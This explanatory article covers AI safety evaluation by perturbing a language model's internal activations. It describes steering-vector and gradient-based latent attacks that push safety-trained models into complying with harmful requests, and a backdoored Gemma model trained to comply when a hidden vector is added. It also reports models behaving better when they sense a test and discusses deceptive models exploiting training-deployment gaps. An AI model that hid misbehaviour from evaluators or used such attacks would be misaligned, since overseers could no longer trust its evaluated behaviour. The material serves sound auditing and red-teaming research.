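# Testing AI honesty and rule-following by perturbing a model's internal activations

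## Why test a model by changing its internal activations?

Internal perturbation testing is a way to evaluate language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents. An evaluator gives the model an ordinary prompt, changes some of the numbers it computes while producing its answer, and checks whether its behavior changes. For instance, the model may comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, or make a false statement instead of a true one. Evaluators more commonly test with prompts alone, running the model on a set of requests, questions and scenarios and counting how often it misbehaves.

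Testing a model with prompts does not show how close it is to failing. A model that refuses every harmful request in a test set may be far from complying with any of them or close to complying with all of them, and the refusals look the same either way. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "audit gap" for the difference between the safety that observation can certify and the weakness that an intervention can expose. Honesty tests have the same problem, since a record of true answers does not show how little it would take to produce a false one. Changing the model's internal activations is one way to measure this. Researchers disagree about how much the results reveal about ordinary use.

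### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers even in small models. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer does the same kind of calculation with its own weights, which are numbers the model learned in training that stay fixed while it runs. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, picks the next token according to those scores, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

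Each layer computes an update, partly from the vectors at earlier positions in the text, and adds it to the vector it receives. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because later layers all work from the same sum, a change at one layer carries forward into everything the model computes afterwards.

An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position. A 50-token prompt in a model with 26 layers produces 1,300 activations. A layer's latent space is the set of all possible activations at that layer, including those that no text produces. A latent perturbation is a vector added to activations during a run. The evaluator replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with h + δ, where δ is the perturbation, and lets the remaining layers run as usual, with the weights and prompt unchanged.

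A model's internal activations are much easier to search than text because they are continuous, while text is made of discrete tokens. An evaluator can move an activation by any amount in any direction. Gradients measure how fast the output changes as each internal number changes, so the evaluator can use them to find the direction that most increases the likelihood of a chosen failure.

Perturbation tests need what auditors call white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines this as full access to the system, including its activations, its gradients and the ability to retrain it. Black-box access allows an evaluator only to send prompts and read outputs. Usage of these terms varies. Charnock and colleagues class a limited view of activations as "grey-box", while *AI Forensics Across White-,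 Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) reserves "white-box" for investigators who also hold the training data and the record of how the developer built the model. A perturbation test requires permission to change activations as well as read them, but it does not require the training data. A search for the most damaging perturbation usually requires gradients too.

### Dispositions and worst cases

Refusal, honesty and rule-following are dispositions, meaning they concern what a model tends to do rather than what it is able to do. A model that can explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen but declines has the capability without the disposition to use it. A false answer shows a gap in capability if the model lacks the right answer, and a problem of disposition if the model has the right answer but doesn't give it.

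Evaluators have only recently begun to measure dispositions as carefully as capabilities. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues (2026) adapted the statistical models behind standardized testing to measure what they call propensities, such as risk aversion and giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. They found that systems with similar capabilities performed differently, in predictable ways, when their propensities differed. Dispositions also change with context. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to shift a model along a scale from −3 to +3 for each propensity.

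This sensitivity to context makes a good disposition harder to establish than a capability. One correct proof is enough to show that a model can prove a theorem. Calling a model honest is also a claim about situations nobody has tested, so an honest answer in one situation isn't enough to establish it.

How much this matters depends on whether the evaluator cares about typical or worst-case behavior. Let p(x) be the probability that a model misbehaves on prompt x. Typical behavior is the average of p(x) over the prompts that users actually send, and worst-case behavior is the largest value of p(x) over all possible prompts. Random sampling works well for estimating the average. If a model behaves well on all 3,000 prompts drawn at random from real traffic, its average failure rate is below roughly 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A 0.1% failure rate would still mean ten thousand failures a day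 on a service that handles ten million prompts a day, and the test doesn't limit how likely the model is to misbehave on a particular prompt outside the sample.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, give two reasons to study the worst case. The first is that real adversaries look for it. The second is that engineers may want to know how a system such as a self-driving car behaves in the worst conditions, even if they don't expect anyone to try to crash it. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent with broad permissions, because a single serious lapse could be damaging whether or not an attacker caused it.

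### The limits of prompt search

An evaluator who wants the worst case can search for it. An input-space attack is a prompt, or an addition to a prompt, that someone has searched for because it makes the model fail. However strong the search, the evaluator only ever tries some subset of prompts, and the maximum over a subset cannot exceed the maximum over the whole:

max p(x) over the prompts tried ≤ max p(x) over all prompts

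The main criticism of prompt-based evaluation in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is that the worst behavior testers find is only a lower bound on the worst behavior the model can produce. A successful attack raises that bound, but failed attacks don't rule out worse behavior. Testers also can't try every prompt. Prompts can run to many thousands of tokens, and Che and colleagues point out that even strings of 20 tokens far outnumber the particles in the known universe. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, as in the Llama 3 models they studied, there are around 10^102 such strings, compared with a usual estimate of about 10^80 particles.

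A search that finds no failures may still be evidence that none exist, if it would probably have found one. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues showed that it can be badly wrong to assume a search is that good. They used two of the strongest automated attacks of the time, ARCA and GBDA, to look for additions to a conversation that would make a model produce toxic text. In the easier of two set-ups, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-2, an older model without safety training, and 8% of the time against Vicuna, a chatbot with such training. GBDA succeeded 16% and 1% of the time, respectively. These results appeared to favor safety training.

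Carlini and colleagues then tested whether the attacks could find solutions that were known to exist. They put many short token sequences in front of fragments of Wikipedia text and recorded what GPT-2 produced next. As targets, they chose next tokens that appeared for only about one sequence in a million, so brute force had already found at least one solution to every test. Given the same number of tokens to work with, ARCA solved 11.1% of the tests and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. The result did not prove that Vicuna was unsafe, because the targets were rare words rather than harmful ones and brute force took too much computation to test models other than GPT-2. But attacks this weak would probably have failed whether or not Vicuna was safe, so the result removed most of the reason for thinking it was.

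The same researchers also attacked chatbots that accept images. Pixel values, like activations, vary almost continuously, so gradients can guide the search for an attack. The attack produced toxic output every time on all four systems they tried. They conjectured that better text attacks would eventually work as well on text-only models. Attacks have since improved. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), one defense let through 2% of attacks from a fixed benchmark but 96% once the attackers searched for ways to beat it.

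Another difficulty is that some models behave better when they detect signs of a test, and more searching does not help much with this. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators should now assume that models are aware of being tested and that this awareness affects any result evaluators get from prompts alone. If so, adding test prompts may only produce more examples of how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

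### Testing beyond the expected load

Safety engineers usually design a building to carry several times the largest load they expect, in case their estimate is wrong. Che and colleagues propose applying the same principle to language models. Evaluators cannot list every prompt a model will face, but they can intervene on the model in ways no ordinary user could and see whether its behavior holds. A model that keeps refusing under these interventions seems to have some safety margin, while one that stops refusing after a slight intervention deserves a closer look, even if no one has found a prompt that makes it fail.

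Jiang and colleagues trained a version of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to refuse harmful requests in normal use but comply when they added a particular vector to its activations. In a test using 24 prompts, the model complied with none of the harmful requests without the vector. It complied with 96% of them when the researchers added the vector at layer 13, at a length equal to 6% of the average activation there. The original Gemma still refused every request with the same vector added. The altered model also kept refusing when the added vector had the same length but a random direction, so its weakness was not general fragility. Jiang and colleagues describe their models as an existence proof that safe behavior and internal weakness can occur together. The experiment leaves open how often ordinary training produces this combination.

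The comparison with buildings is useful, but it makes assumptions that researchers have not yet settled for language models. An engineer can state the expected load and the test load in the same units, but no agreed unit relates a 6% push at layer 13 to anything a user might type. A large enough perturbation can make any model produce almost anything, so evaluators set a perturbation budget, the largest size that a test allows. Researchers disagree about what such a budget means. In the Gemma experiment, two pushes of the same length had opposite results, which suggests that length alone is a poor measure of severity.

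The building comparison also assumes that weakness under the test load is related to weakness in use. A perturbation might put a model into a state that no prompt would ever produce, and a failure there could be irrelevant to someone who can only send prompts. Che and colleagues found mixed evidence. Across 65 versions of a Llama model that they had trained to forget hazardous biology, the versions more vulnerable to internal attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to prompt attacks. Across nine models with different training against harmful requests, they found no clear correlation, though nine models are too few to rule one out. The evidence for a link is therefore weaker for dispositions, such as refusal, than for suppressed capabilities, such as the biology knowledge.

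### Who can run such tests

Much of the research uses small open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, because anyone with suitable hardware can perturb a model whose developer has published the weights. Researchers can also more easily argue that internal weaknesses matter in these models, because a malicious user who downloads the weights could alter the activations just as an evaluator does and cause the same failures in practice.

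Developers of closed models can change their models' internal activations, and already do so in testing. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic has suppressed internal signals related to test awareness in its Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview models during safety evaluations, and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehavior. Outside auditors have had much less access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most third-party evaluations, and GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) found that these evaluations had still mostly worked through external interfaces.

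AI companies began to change their arrangements with outside evaluators that autumn. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. Critics of the OpenAI program told NPR that its scope was very narrow and that few of the assessors seemed free to talk to staff (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Access to a company's offices and documents does not necessarily include permission to alter a model's activations. Apollo Research had specifically asked for that permission in May, proposing that outside evaluators get the equivalent of any internal steering tools a developer uses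 in its own safety tests.

Companies resist giving auditors deeper access because it could expose trade secrets and private data, and there is little evidence yet on how much it would add. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie detectors on the replies and internal activations of four large language models, varying how much of each model the detector could use. Access to a single hidden layer made an important difference, while extra data and computing power helped modestly. The detectors only read activations, so the study does not show what auditors would gain from changing them. Charnock and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a developer offers some white-box tools through a controlled interface and keeps the weights private.

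## How are internal perturbations built and applied?

An evaluator can compute a latent perturbation from examples of a behavior, search for one by optimization, or draw one at random.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a fixed direction linked to a concept or behavior. To compute one, an evaluator collects two sets of text that differ in the behavior, such as answers a model gave when told to be honest and answers it gave when told to deceive. The evaluator runs both sets through the model, records the activations at one layer, averages each set and subtracts:

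v = (average activation on the positive set) − (average activation on the negative set)

During a test, the evaluator adds a multiple of v to the activation h at that layer:

h → h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the perturbation, and a negative α pushes away from the behavior. Researchers call v a difference-of-means vector. Subtracting one mean from the other should cancel what the two sets have in common, such as their topics, and leave what separates them.

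Suppose a model's activations had only three numbers. Two honest answers give (2, 1, 1) and (3, 3, 0), which average to (2.5, 2, 0.5). Two deceptive answers to the same questions give (1, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2), which average to (1, 2, 2.5). Subtracting the deceptive average from the honest one gives (1.5, 0, −2). The middle number cancels because it depended on the question, not on honesty. Dividing the difference by its length, 2.5, gives the unit vector (0.6, 0, −0.8). To test honesty on a new prompt with activation (2, 1, 2), the evaluator pushes against this direction by adding α = −0.5 times the unit vector, which gives (1.7, 1, 2.4). This change has length 0.5, about 17% of the original activation's length of 3.

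In practice, methods differ mainly in how they produce the contrast. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) uses 20 questions, along with five system prompts that bring out the behavior and five that bring out a contrasting one. A second language model removes answers that don't follow their system prompt, and the method averages activations over every token of the remaining answers. *AuditBench* (2026), which compares auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviors, contrasts answers to prompts asking for honesty with answers to prompts asking for deception. It adds the resulting vector at layer 40 with α = 0.75, because in preliminary tests that strength worked well at getting models to confess.

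In their Gemma experiment, Jiang and colleagues used the same arithmetic to compare two models. They ran harmful requests through the original model and a version they had trained to comply, then subtracted one model's average activations at the last token of the prompt from the other's. An auditor copying this method would first have to train a harmful version of the model.

Evaluators can also get a direction from two sets of examples by using a probe or principal component analysis. A probe is a simple classifier trained to distinguish the sets by their activations, and its weights form a vector that evaluators can add to the model's activations. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a collection of vectors varies most. Applied to differences between randomly paired activations, it gives a candidate direction without labels, assuming the behavior is the largest source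 of variation. *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) uses the difference of means, citing evidence that it often steers better than principal components.

*A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2024) compared all three methods. Probes detected concepts best, but the best detector of a concept was not always the best at steering the model. A direction can separate two sets of text very well even if later layers don't use it to compute the next word.

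A steering vector's name is only a hypothesis about what the vector does. Von Rütte and colleagues tried to steer models toward "appropriateness", which they defined as complying with harmless requests and refusing toxic ones, but the models did not distinguish this from compliance in general. An "honesty" vector could similarly change tone or confidence if the honest and deceptive examples used to build it happened to differ in those ways. Even a well-chosen vector may not work on every prompt. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) describes steering as effective on average but unreliable for many behaviors, with effects that vary from one input to the next.

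### Optimized attacks

A difference-of-means vector is rarely the most damaging push available, because nothing in the recipe looks for damage. A latent adversarial attack does. The evaluator chooses a target response y that would count as a failure, or as the start of one, and searches for the perturbation δ that makes it most likely. The search minimizes a loss, L, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y:

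minimize L(h + δ; y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget.

The usual method is projected gradient descent, which repeats two operations. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss rises with each entry of δ. The search takes a small step in the opposite direction, which lowers the loss. If the step leaves δ over budget, the search replaces it with the nearest perturbation that is within budget. This replacement is the projection, written Π:

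δ ← Π(δ − η∇L)

The step size is η. The search then computes a new gradient from the new position and repeats.

The projection's effect depends on how the evaluator measures the perturbation's size. Suppose the budget is 0.5 and a step takes δ to (0.6, 0, −0.8), which has length 1. If the budget limits ordinary length (the ℓ2 norm), the projection halves every entry and gives (0.3, 0, −0.4). If it limits the largest absolute entry (the ℓ∞ norm), the projection clips each entry to between −0.5 and 0.5 and gives (0.5, 0, −0.5). The same budget therefore allows a longer perturbation under the ℓ∞ norm.

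Jiang and colleagues limited the size of the perturbation δ in two ways. In their main sweep across layers, they capped its largest entry at between 0.05% and 0.5% of the largest entry in the prompt's activations. The search took ten steps, each a quarter of that cap, toward making the model begin its response with a short affirmative phrase. In a separate test, they capped the length of δ at that of the vector they had trained the model to respond to. This search took 16 steps and had no information about the vector's direction, so it could not succeed by simply replaying the vector.

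An attack can also be untargeted, meaning it makes a good response less likely without specifying a bad one. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe both kinds in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, but focus on targeted attacks, which they used to train models as well as to break them. They usually got better results by perturbing several layers at once, each with its own ℓ2 budget, and settled on four evenly spaced layers.

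### Random perturbations and the Activation Steering Attack

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, introduced a simpler procedure called the Activation Steering Attack. The basic version uses random noise and needs no contrasting examples, target response or gradients. The evaluator records the model's normal answer to a harmful request, draws a random vector δ, rescales it and adds it to the activation at one layer while the model generates an answer. The rescaling formula is

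δ′ = μ(h) + σ(h) × (δ − μ(δ)) / σ(δ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a vector's entries. The formula gives the noise the same mean and spread as the activation it will join.

This rescaling makes the noise δ′ exactly as long as the activation h, because a vector's length depends only on how many entries it has and on their mean and standard deviation. Relative to the activation, the noise is therefore more than 16 times as long as the 6% push in the Gemma experiment, although Gu and colleagues describe such perturbations as minor.

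To measure the effect, Gu and colleagues calculate how improbable the model's original answer has become:

L(x, y) = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is the original answer, and π gives the probability of each token in y given x and the preceding tokens of y. If the original answer was a refusal, a higher value means that the perturbation has made that refusal less likely. The measure works for any prompt, and nobody has to write a harmful target. On its own, it cannot distinguish a harmful answer from gibberish or from a refusal in different words, because the original wording becomes less likely in all three cases.

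Gu and colleagues therefore had another language model, QwQ-32B, judge whether the new answers were unsafe. Its judgments matched human labels on 79 of 100 answers, more than either of the other two judges they tried. Every success rate in the study is subject to this error of about one in five.

A second version of the attack replaces the noise with a single gradient. The evaluator places a target text after the prompt, computes the loss on that text, and takes the gradient with respect to the activation at the chosen layer. The evaluator then rescales the gradient and adds it to the activation at the last token of the prompt. This takes far less compute than repeated optimization, but the gradient only describes the slope of the loss at the starting point. The slope may be very different after a perturbation as large as the activation itself, which is why projected gradient descent recomputes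 it at each step.

Anyone reproducing this version should check the details against the code. Gu and colleagues give the step in two forms, one using only the signs of the gradient's entries and the other using the rescaled gradient. Both forms add the gradient of the loss, but making the target text more likely requires subtracting it, at least for a small step.

### Choices that change the result

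Two evaluators can use the same method on the same model and reach different results because they perturbed different layers. Jiang and colleagues tried their 6% push at a range of layers in the altered Gemma model, and it produced compliance only at layer 13. *Where to Steer* (2026) uses a small mathematical example to show that the best layer can also differ between inputs, and that steering at the wrong layer can have the opposite of the intended effect on behavior.

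Testing every layer avoids the risk of choosing the wrong one, but it makes the scoring method more important. Gu and colleagues report two success rates. One counts a prompt as broken if the attack works at any layer, and the other measures success at the single most vulnerable layer. On a model with 32 layers, the first gives the attack 32 chances at each prompt, so it will usually be much higher than the second and is not comparable with results from a study that tested one layer.

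The evaluator also chooses which token positions to change and for how long. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt, which can still affect the whole answer because the model uses its activations for the prompt each time it produces a new token. AuditBench adds its vectors at every position in the context. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds its vectors again at each step of generation. Unlike a continuous perturbation, one that stops after the prompt leaves the model some chance to return to its usual behavior partway through an answer. When Gu and colleagues repeated their perturbation at every step, the attack succeeded more often as answers grew from 20 to 100 tokens, and the model's predictions moved steadily further from normal.

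An evaluator can use one perturbation for every prompt or build a new one for each. A steering vector is universal, meaning the evaluator computes it once and reuses it across prompts. The optimized attack by Jiang and colleagues instead finds a separate vector for every position in every prompt. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries, so a universal vector has 2,304 adjustable numbers, while an attack of this kind on a 50-token prompt has 115,200. The extra freedom makes failures easier to find, but each failure may depend on details of a single prompt. A universal vector that also causes failures on prompts the evaluator did not use to build it is better evidence of a weakness that many prompts share.

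The success of a targeted attack also depends on the target text. In the gradient version of the Activation Steering Attack, replacing a compliant target with a refusal cut success at the most vulnerable layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct from 74% to 28%. Some targets are very short. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) defines its loss on only the first token of the answer, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and Jiang and colleagues use the first few words of a compliant reply. Short targets take little compute and don't require anyone to write out harmful material. But a model can begin with the target words and then refuse, so the evaluator still has to judge the full answer.

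The target is an even bigger problem in honesty tests. If an attack makes one particular false sentence likely, it may only be forcing those words. To show that the model's disposition changed, the evaluator would want the same perturbation to produce false answers to other questions, including ones where the target sentence would make no sense.

### Random controls

A random control, like the one in the Gemma experiment, repeats the test with a random perturbation of equal size to check whether the original direction mattered. This works well because activations have so many dimensions. With 2,304 dimensions, a random perturbation is typically almost perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance, with only about 1/48 of its length along that direction.

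The control and the attack have to match in actual size, not only in the limit set on them. For their sweep across layers, Jiang and colleagues drew each entry of the control at random from the range the budget allowed. An attack that pushes every entry to its limit is about 1.7 times as long as a typical random draw, so part of any difference in effect could come from length. Their separate test at the targeted layer avoided this problem by giving the control the same length as the attack.

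One random draw may also be unrepresentative. Gu and colleagues ran their random attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three seeds, the numbers that determine which noise the computer generates. The attack's success rate at the most vulnerable layer was 42%, 56% and 65%. They therefore fixed one seed for their other experiments, which makes those results repeatable but does not show how much they depend on that seed. Running several seeds and reporting the range would be more informative.

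Passing a random control does not prove that a vector represents what its label says. Random noise has none of the structure of a real concept, so a vector for some unrelated behavior might cause the same failure even if random noise does not. *Behavioral Couplings* includes a stricter comparison, which steers the model with the vector for one behavior and measures another. It then repeats the test after removing the part of the vector that lies along the other behavior's direction.

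### Coherence checks

Strong perturbations can stop a model from producing sensible text. If an evaluator detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help", gibberish will look like a successful attack. Gu and colleagues used a judge instructed to count irrelevant or nonsensical answers as safe unless they posed some potential harm, which reduces this error.

Fan and colleagues use this distinction to label steering attempts. An attempt under-steers if the intended concept is missing, over-steers if the model no longer answers the prompt coherently, and otherwise succeeds. They labeled 1.4 million answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and a range of strengths. As α rose, under-steering became less common and over-steering more common, so the success rate first rose and then fell. Only 11% to 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and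 method, though these averages include many strengths that were too weak or too strong. The useful range of α varied widely between concepts. In two of the models, vectors from probes needed an α about 20 times as large as difference-of-means vectors did to have a similar effect, so α is a poor measure of the size of a push unless the evaluator also reports the vector's length.

Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, gives an automatic check. Gu and colleagues used it to test their rescaling formula. Answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average perplexity of about 702 with rescaled noise and above 620,000 with raw noise. The model's normal answers averaged 886, which is very high for text a model wrote itself, so a few extreme answers may dominate these averages. Rescaling made little difference for the Qwen models.

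Other researchers test whether the model can still complete tasks and write fluently. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) discards any result in which the model completes fewer than 80% of tasks. Von Rütte and colleagues instead combine the strength of the steering effect and the loss of fluency into one score, so a vector scores lower if it makes the text less fluent.

### Searching without a named failure

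All of the targeted methods require an evaluator to decide in advance what to look for. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, proposed searching for any perturbation with an unusually large effect. Their method, known as MELBO, adds a vector θ at an early layer and adjusts it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In simplified form:

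maximize ‖(later activations with θ) − (later activations without θ)‖, subject to ‖θ‖ = R

The evaluator then reads the model's answers under each vector to find out what that vector does. Different random starting points can lead to different vectors. The evaluator can also require each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones, so that the search does not keep finding the same behavior.

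Mack and Turner expected that a small R would do nothing and a large one would produce gibberish. For most of their examples, they found a value in between that gave varied but fluent answers. Random vectors of the same length usually only reworded the model's normal answer. They think this is because the effects of most directions die out in later layers, so a direction with a large, lasting effect is probably one that the model uses.

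In one test, researchers trained vectors on a single arithmetic prompt for a small Qwen model that normally guessed the answer. One vector made the model work step by step, and its accuracy on similar problems rose from 11% to 63%. The search had no information about step-by-step reasoning or about which answers were correct. The method also detected some backdoors, which are behaviors trained into a model to appear only after a hidden trigger, but it missed subtler ones. A person also has to read through many answers to find the vectors that change the model's behavior in a useful way. Of 32 vectors trained on a request that Qwen-14B-Chat refuses, most only reworded the refusal.

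Later work made the search faster. *Deep Causal Transcoding*, Mack and Turner's follow-up from December 2024, trains a small network to imitate how changes at the early layer affect the later one. Each unit of that network contains a direction that can serve as a steering vector. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the method can learn 512 vectors from one prompt in about 30 seconds on a single high-end processor. It also includes a procedure for choosing the vectors' length, which previously required trial and error.

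*Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (Ayyub and Strand, 2026) uses a still simpler approximation. For a very small push, the change at the later layer is roughly proportional to the push, as described by a matrix called the Jacobian. The directions that this matrix amplifies most become the steering vectors. A standard algorithm finds them in about 15 forward passes per pair of layers, few enough to make mapping every pair in a model practical.

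The approximation cannot distinguish a direction from its opposite, since both produce a change of the same size, so an evaluator has to try both, and they may affect behavior very differently. Ayyub's blog post on the method, *Power Steering*, also reports that one fixed strength did not suit every layer of Qwen3-8B. Typical vector sizes varied about fiftyfold across the layers, so the same push produced incoherent text at early layers and had little effect at late ones. Scaling each push to 35% of the activation's length largely solved this.

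Ayyub and Strand found that both their method and MELBO steered Qwen3-14B more strongly than ordinary contrastive vectors across seven sets of questions about risky AI behavior. In the blog post's earlier comparison on two sets of questions, the contrastive vector never stopped the model from giving a clear answer, but the other methods did so increasingly often at high strengths. That comparison also favored the unsupervised methods, because Ayyub trained 12 vectors with each and picked the best using the evaluation questions, but computed only one contrastive vector.

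*Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors* instead looks for changes in the model's output. The author trained 20 small add-ons to a Qwen model, rewarding each for changing which words the model predicted and penalizing unconfident predictions to discourage gibberish. The author then compared activations with and without each add-on to extract a vector. Only five of the 20 vectors closely reproduced the behavior of their add-on. One of the other add-ons made the model rude almost everywhere, but adding its vector to the original model did not make it rude. A search limited to single fixed vectors could therefore miss behaviors like this one.

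## What does passing or failing such a test prove about the worst case?

Testing a model on prompts cannot rule out failures on untested prompts. Perturbing its internal activations might get around this, because a region of latent space can contain the activations from an enormous number of prompts. A proof that the model behaves well everywhere in that region would cover all of those prompts.

### The inclusion argument

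Suppose a model handles a prompt x well. Let h(x) be its activations at one layer, taken over all token positions. If someone rewrites the prompt as x′, the activations become h(x′), and the difference between the two is a latent perturbation. Now choose a class of rewritten prompts, such as paraphrases of x, and a perturbation budget ε. The argument needs two premises:

Inclusion: ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ≤ ε for every prompt x′ in the class

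Safety: no perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε makes the model fail

If both are true, no prompt in the class makes the model fail. The evaluator doesn't have to search for dangerous prompts or know what they would look like.

A failure inside the region doesn't prove that any prompt can cause the same failure, because the region also contains activations that no prompt produces. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random steering vector almost never leads to a prompt-reachable state, which is a set of activations that some actual prompt produces in the unmodified model. A pass is conclusive provided the evaluator can prove both premises, unlike in prompt testing, where only a failure is conclusive.

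The perturbation also has to cover everything that a different prompt would change. The first token of an answer depends on the prompt only through the activations at any one layer, so perturbing that layer is enough for that token. Later tokens are harder to cover, because the model attends to the prompt's activations in every layer as it processes each new token. A perturbation at layer 13 leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so it does not fully reproduce the effect of a different prompt on a long answer. Perturbing the vectors that enter the first layer avoids this, since the model computes everything else from them. Prompts of different lengths also produce different numbers of activations, so the subtraction needs a rule for matching them up.

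The tested region may easily fail to include the activations it is meant to cover, and whether it does depends on the model. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three guardrail classifiers, which are models that flag harmful text, and drew a box in latent space around the activations from 9,900 toxic texts. For a classifier built on GPT-2, the box contained 83% of the activations from 100 other toxic texts, but for one built on Llama-3.1-8B it contained only 23%. A proof of good behavior inside the Llama box would therefore not have covered most of the new toxic texts. A larger box would include more of them, but it would also be more likely to contain failures.

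### Relaxed adversarial training

The idea of testing a model on more than its possible inputs comes from work on adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave better on them. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger analyzed Paul Christiano's version of this idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. Both researchers wanted models that never behave "unacceptably". Making an honest mistake or doing nothing useful would be acceptable by this standard, but deceiving the overseer might not be.

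Hubinger explains why a record of good behavior is not enough, even without an adversary. Suppose a model behaves acceptably n times in a row in training, and every possible failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand. The chance of at least one unacceptable act in the next m uses is then

m / (n + m + 1)

After a million good results, the chance of a failure in the next million uses is still about 50%. This estimate assumes that training and deployment are indistinguishable, but a deceptive model would look for differences between them.

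Christiano's example is a model that behaves badly only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody was known to have factored. An adversary could understand exactly how the model works and still be unable to write a prompt that triggers the bad behavior. But someone might publish the factors after deployment, and the model would then misbehave on any input containing them. Many other triggers would work the same way, because recognizing something is often much easier than producing it.

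Christiano's solution was to relax the adversary's task by letting it describe an input instead of writing one, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". He called such a description a pseudo-input. It should be reasonably easy for a model to behave well on every pseudo-input the rules allow, and easy for the adversary to find one that causes bad behavior if any exist. The rules must exclude descriptions such as "inputs that make the model want to kill everyone", which no model could pass because the failure is part of the description. A perturbation budget has a similar purpose in latent space.

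Hubinger preferred to weight pseudo-inputs, which are descriptions of possible situations, by their probability. He had the adversary look for the description that maximizes the chance of the situation arising in deployment multiplied by the chance of the model misbehaving in it. A perturbation budget is cruder because it gives equal weight to every state within ε and none to states beyond it.

Latent perturbations are one practical way to relax the adversary's task. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) argues that models represent concepts more compactly and abstractly in their inner layers, so an attack there might set off a failure without the input that normally triggers it. In the RSA-2048 example, the model has to check the factors and pass the result to later layers, so a perturbation could supply a positive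 result without anyone factoring the number. But if the model encodes that result in a complicated way, the necessary perturbation might be larger than the test allows or too hard to find.

Hubinger concluded that the main difficulty was transparency. An overseer would have to understand a model's internals well enough to verify that the model was acceptable, and should otherwise remain uncertain. A latent attack doesn't provide this understanding, even when it reveals a failure.

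### Attacks and certificates

Let r be the length of the shortest perturbation that makes a model fail on a given prompt. If an attack succeeds with a perturbation of length s, then r is at most s. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to some length R causes a failure, so r is greater than R. An attack that searches up to length ε and finds nothing gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on r, because it may have missed a perturbation much shorter than ε that causes a failure.

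This is a serious gap in the inclusion argument as evaluators usually apply it. The argument needs the worst behavior anywhere in the region, but an attack only finds the worst behavior among the points it visits:

worst prompt in the class ≤ worst point in the region

worst point the attack finds ≤ worst point in the region

The worst prompt could cause a more serious failure than the attack found. Projected gradient descent follows the local slope, so it can stop at a point where no small step makes the model's behavior worse, even though a failure exists elsewhere in the search region. Using more steps and starting points makes a pass more convincing but doesn't prove that the region contains no failures.

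In a simple linear model, one can calculate the exact distance to failure. Suppose a model refuses a request as long as the score w · h + b is above zero, where h is the activation, w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. The score is currently 3, which is the safety margin, and w has length 0.5. Pushing h directly against w lowers the score by 0.5 for each unit of distance, and no other direction lowers it faster. The distance to failure is therefore

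r = margin / ‖w‖ = 3 / 0.5 = 6

The calculation gives the best possible attack, a push of length 6 in the worst direction, which brings the score to zero. It also certifies that any shorter push leaves the score positive.

Random pushes can make a model look much more robust than it is. If activations have 3,072 entries, a random direction typically has only about 1/55 of its length along w, because √3,072 is about 55. A random push of length 6 therefore changes the score by only about 0.05, and half of all random pushes raise it. A random push that lowers the score would typically need a length of about 330 to cause a failure. At length 60, ten times the length of the shortest push that causes a failure, only about one random push in 70 million would succeed, so an evaluator could try a million and see no failures. Random pushes are useful as controls but not as the only test.

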